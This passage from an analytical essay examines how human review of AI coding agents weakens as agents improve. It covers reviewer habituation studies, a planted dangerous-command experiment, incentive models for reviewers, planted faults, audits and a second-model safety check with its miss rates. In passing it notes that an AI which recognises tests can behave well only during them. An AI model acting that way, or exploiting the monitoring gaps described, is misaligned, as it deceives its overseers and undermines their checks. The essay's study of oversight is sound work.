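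Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. After adjusting for how busy developers were, they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they acknowledge that such measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. However, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times with heavy AI use while all pull requests grew 1.8 times, and the records don't show whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

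The reviews that people still did were no quicker. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review than other changes of similar size by the same author, and drew about 9% more comments. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than those from people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds, though He and colleagues found no such difference. The effort a check takes, *k*, has therefore not fallen to make up for the extra volume.

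### Reviewers who get used to an agent

Open-source projects offer a wider view because their code and reviews are public, but a missing review there is weak evidence of trust. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of coding agents' pull requests in popular projects, but notes that maintainers may read code without recording a review. Programmers also accepted some of each other's work without review before coding agents existed. In an earlier sample, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) found no explicit review for 58% of agents' pull requests and 75% of people's.

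*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 reviewers over time, covering 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%. The pull requests had not become smaller, and approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a related study, found that the increase in approval was correlated with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the calendar date, although only 65% of reviewers showed the increase.

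*Habituation at the Gate* interprets this as reflexive approval under a growing workload, partly because pull requests also waited 3.5 times as long for review. That is plausible, but a reviewer who has learned what an agent does well and gives it those tasks could reasonably produce the same figures, because he would find less to object to and approve more. A researcher would have to know what the reviewer should have caught to tell the two explanations apart.

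### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

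Some of the drop could be sensible rather than a result of fatigue. Under the counting rule used to judge Chen's teammate, someone who has seen 50 harmless requests should estimate a 1 in 52 chance that the next is dangerous. Even at those odds, a command that takes 5 cents' worth of effort to read is worth reading if a bad one would cost more than $2.60. A programmer with real files at stake should therefore have gone on reading, but the testers were working in a test environment and had less to lose. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start.

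Anthropic published the result to justify replacing these requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people did badly. But the gap is large, and figures from ordinary use support it. Users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone proves little, because most of the commands are surely harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting work, so they do read when the question seems worth reading.

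### Why a better agent is harder to check

Psychologists described this pattern long before coding agents existed. In 1996 Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray had people run a simulated milk-pasteurising plant with automatic pumps, and found that the more the operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later research in 2010 and concluded that what they called *complacency* makes operators miss failures mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice does not eliminate it.

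A reviewer's incentives weaken as well. He is now an agent himself, since his employer relies on him to check the machine and can't easily see whether he does. Suppose that a thorough review costs him effort worth $5 and exposes any fault. If his employer pays him only for faults found, a review is worth his while when the bonus multiplied by *f*, the share of changes with a fault, is at least $5. The bonus must therefore be at least the cost of a check divided by *f*:

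- at *f* = 10%, it is $50, or 10 times the cost of a check;
- at *f* = 0.1%, it is $5,000, or 1,000 times the cost.

The employer pays an average of $5 per review in both cases. But at the lower failure rate, the reviewer has a 37% chance of finding nothing in 1,000 reviews, and he could earn $5,000 by planting a fault and then finding it.

Paying for sound finished work is safer but much more expensive. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the problem *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*. The more reliable an AI system becomes, the harder and costlier it may be to motivate people to oversee it, according to Knowledge at Wharton's summary, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Yin, Su and Li (2026) trace the problem to free-riding in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. A reviewer paid *R* for each sound change collects it with probability 1 − *f* even if he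 never checks. Checking raises his expected pay by only *fR*, so *R* must again be at least $5/*f*, but this time the employer pays it on almost every change.

At *f* = 0.1%, that is $5,000 per change to avert a fault in one change out of a thousand. An employer who could do the $5 review herself should do so if a fault would cost her more than $5,000. If she has to pay a reviewer by results, the review is worthwhile only if a fault would cost her more than $5 million. Fining the reviewer $5,000 for each missed fault would motivate him just as well and cost her far less, but few people would take the job.

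Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on the accuracy of finished work, the minimum payment grows without limit as *f* approaches zero, though possibly only with the logarithm of 1/*f*. With logarithmic growth, the minimum triples as *f* falls from 10% to 0.1%, whereas payments proportional to accuracy rise a hundredfold. Most programmers earn salaries, and many take pride in careful reviews, but the same arithmetic applies to any reward that depends on finding something, including the satisfaction of finding it.

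Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested a similar prediction on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés. According to Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, they judged the applicants' mathematical ability. Big Think reports that recruiters with a better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did worse than those with a weaker one. Those with the weaker AI stayed alert and improved as they went along.

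This result goes beyond a loss of attention. Someone who always accepts the better AI's recommendation is exactly as accurate as that AI. For the group with the better AI to do worse than the other group, either the alert recruiters must have been more accurate than the better AI on its own, or the inattentive ones must sometimes have overruled it when it was right. In the first case the employer should make the recruiters more attentive, but in the second she might do better to leave them inattentive, a possibility that Collins raises in his title.

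### Earned trust or neglect

Under the one-shot rule, a reviewer should check less as an agent improves. If a missed fault costs $400 and a review costs $20, reviewing is worthwhile only while more than 5% of changes contain a fault. A programmer is therefore right to stop reviewing when the fault rate *f* has fallen to 2%, but is neglecting his work if he stops at 10% because he is tired. Both cases leave the same record of changes approved without comment.

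Some evidence suggests that this trust is earned. Anthropic reports that its own staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In the later study of expertise, people with at least a moderate grasp of the task, who delegated more per instruction than novices, had a verified success in 28% to 33% of sessions, compared with 15% for novices. However, Claude judged the success in both cases, and Anthropic did not observe what happened to the work afterward.

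The planted command is the best evidence of neglect, because most testers approved it even though they would have recognised it as dangerous if they had read it carefully. The company that doubled its output fits neither description well. Its reviewers resemble the poor customer who would like a second opinion on every repair but cannot afford one. They had twice as much to review, so their silence may not reflect their opinion of the agent.

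A steady rate of reverted changes does not show that reviewers are still effective either. Suppose an agent puts a fault in 10% of its changes and reviewers catch 60% of them, so 4% of changes reach the product with a fault. If the agent improves to 5% but reviewers catch only 20% of the faults, the figure is still 4%. The company would see no change in quality even though its reviewers had become a third as effective.

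An employer could find out by measuring the two rates separately. It could plant faults to see what share the reviewers catch, and about 20 before and 20 after would usually be enough to detect a fall from 60% to 20%. To find as many natural faults, an expert would have to check about 200 changes at the first failure rate and 400 at the second. The employer could also halve the workload of some reviewers, chosen at random. Overloaded reviewers would start reading the changes again, but those who had been skipping checks because they trusted the agent would have little reason to change. Using two agents with different records would identify idle reviewers, just as it would identify the idle customer.

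### Audits, planted faults and second opinions

An employer can learn from random audits of merged code how many faults get through, but only slowly when faults are rare. By the 3/*f* rule, she needs about 3,000 clean audits to show that fewer than one change in 1,000 has a serious fault. That is as many changes as 68 of the company's developers produced in a month. Audits also don't fix the reviewers' incentives. Yin and colleagues' proof covers random spot checks, because an audit of finished work can reward a careful reviewer only where the agent made a mistake. Occasional checks did deter exploiters in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because the traders were checking for dishonesty and an exploiter could be dishonest as often as it liked.

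Planted faults restore the incentive to review. If the employer puts a fault in 2% of changes and pays $250 for each one found, a review that costs $5 is worth doing however good the agent has become, and she pays an average of $5 per change. Yin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for workers who know the rules and respond to them rationally. They suggest making the faults by altering the AI's output or reusing its past mistakes. Somebody must then make sure that no planted fault reaches the product. A reviewer who learns to recognise planted faults can look only for those, just as an AI that recognises tests can choose to behave well only during them.

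Automatic tests can make checking easier, as a good explanation can. A programmer can run code and see whether it works, and Anthropic gives this as a reason why people can supervise coding agents without approving each step. It expects trust to develop more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking may take much more effort. Tests run the same way after 50 changes, when a human reviewer may be bored, but they cover only the failures that somebody anticipated. When the agent writes both the code and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both. The field studies mostly count reviews, so they don't show how many faults the tests caught.

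In the experiment with the dangerous command, Anthropic's automatic check, which uses a second model as the reviewer, blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. People blocked 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only six of the 116 that it missed, or 5%. Requiring both approvals would therefore have raised the total blocked to just 943. Anthropic gives no figure for harmless commands blocked by mistake, and users would soon switch off a check that stopped too many of them. A dangerous command is also easier to spot than a subtle error in a thousand lines of code, so the 89% rate may not hold for pull requests.

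A second model may be most useful for choosing which commands people review. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and the model flags 89% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 commands it would flag 1,088, of which 89 are dangerous. A person who reviews only the flagged commands finds a real danger in about one in 12, and the bonus needed to keep him looking falls from 1,000 times the cost of a check to about 12 times. The other 11 dangerous commands go through unseen, so the employer still has to audit the unflagged commands or plant faults among them to learn how many dangerous ones the model misses.
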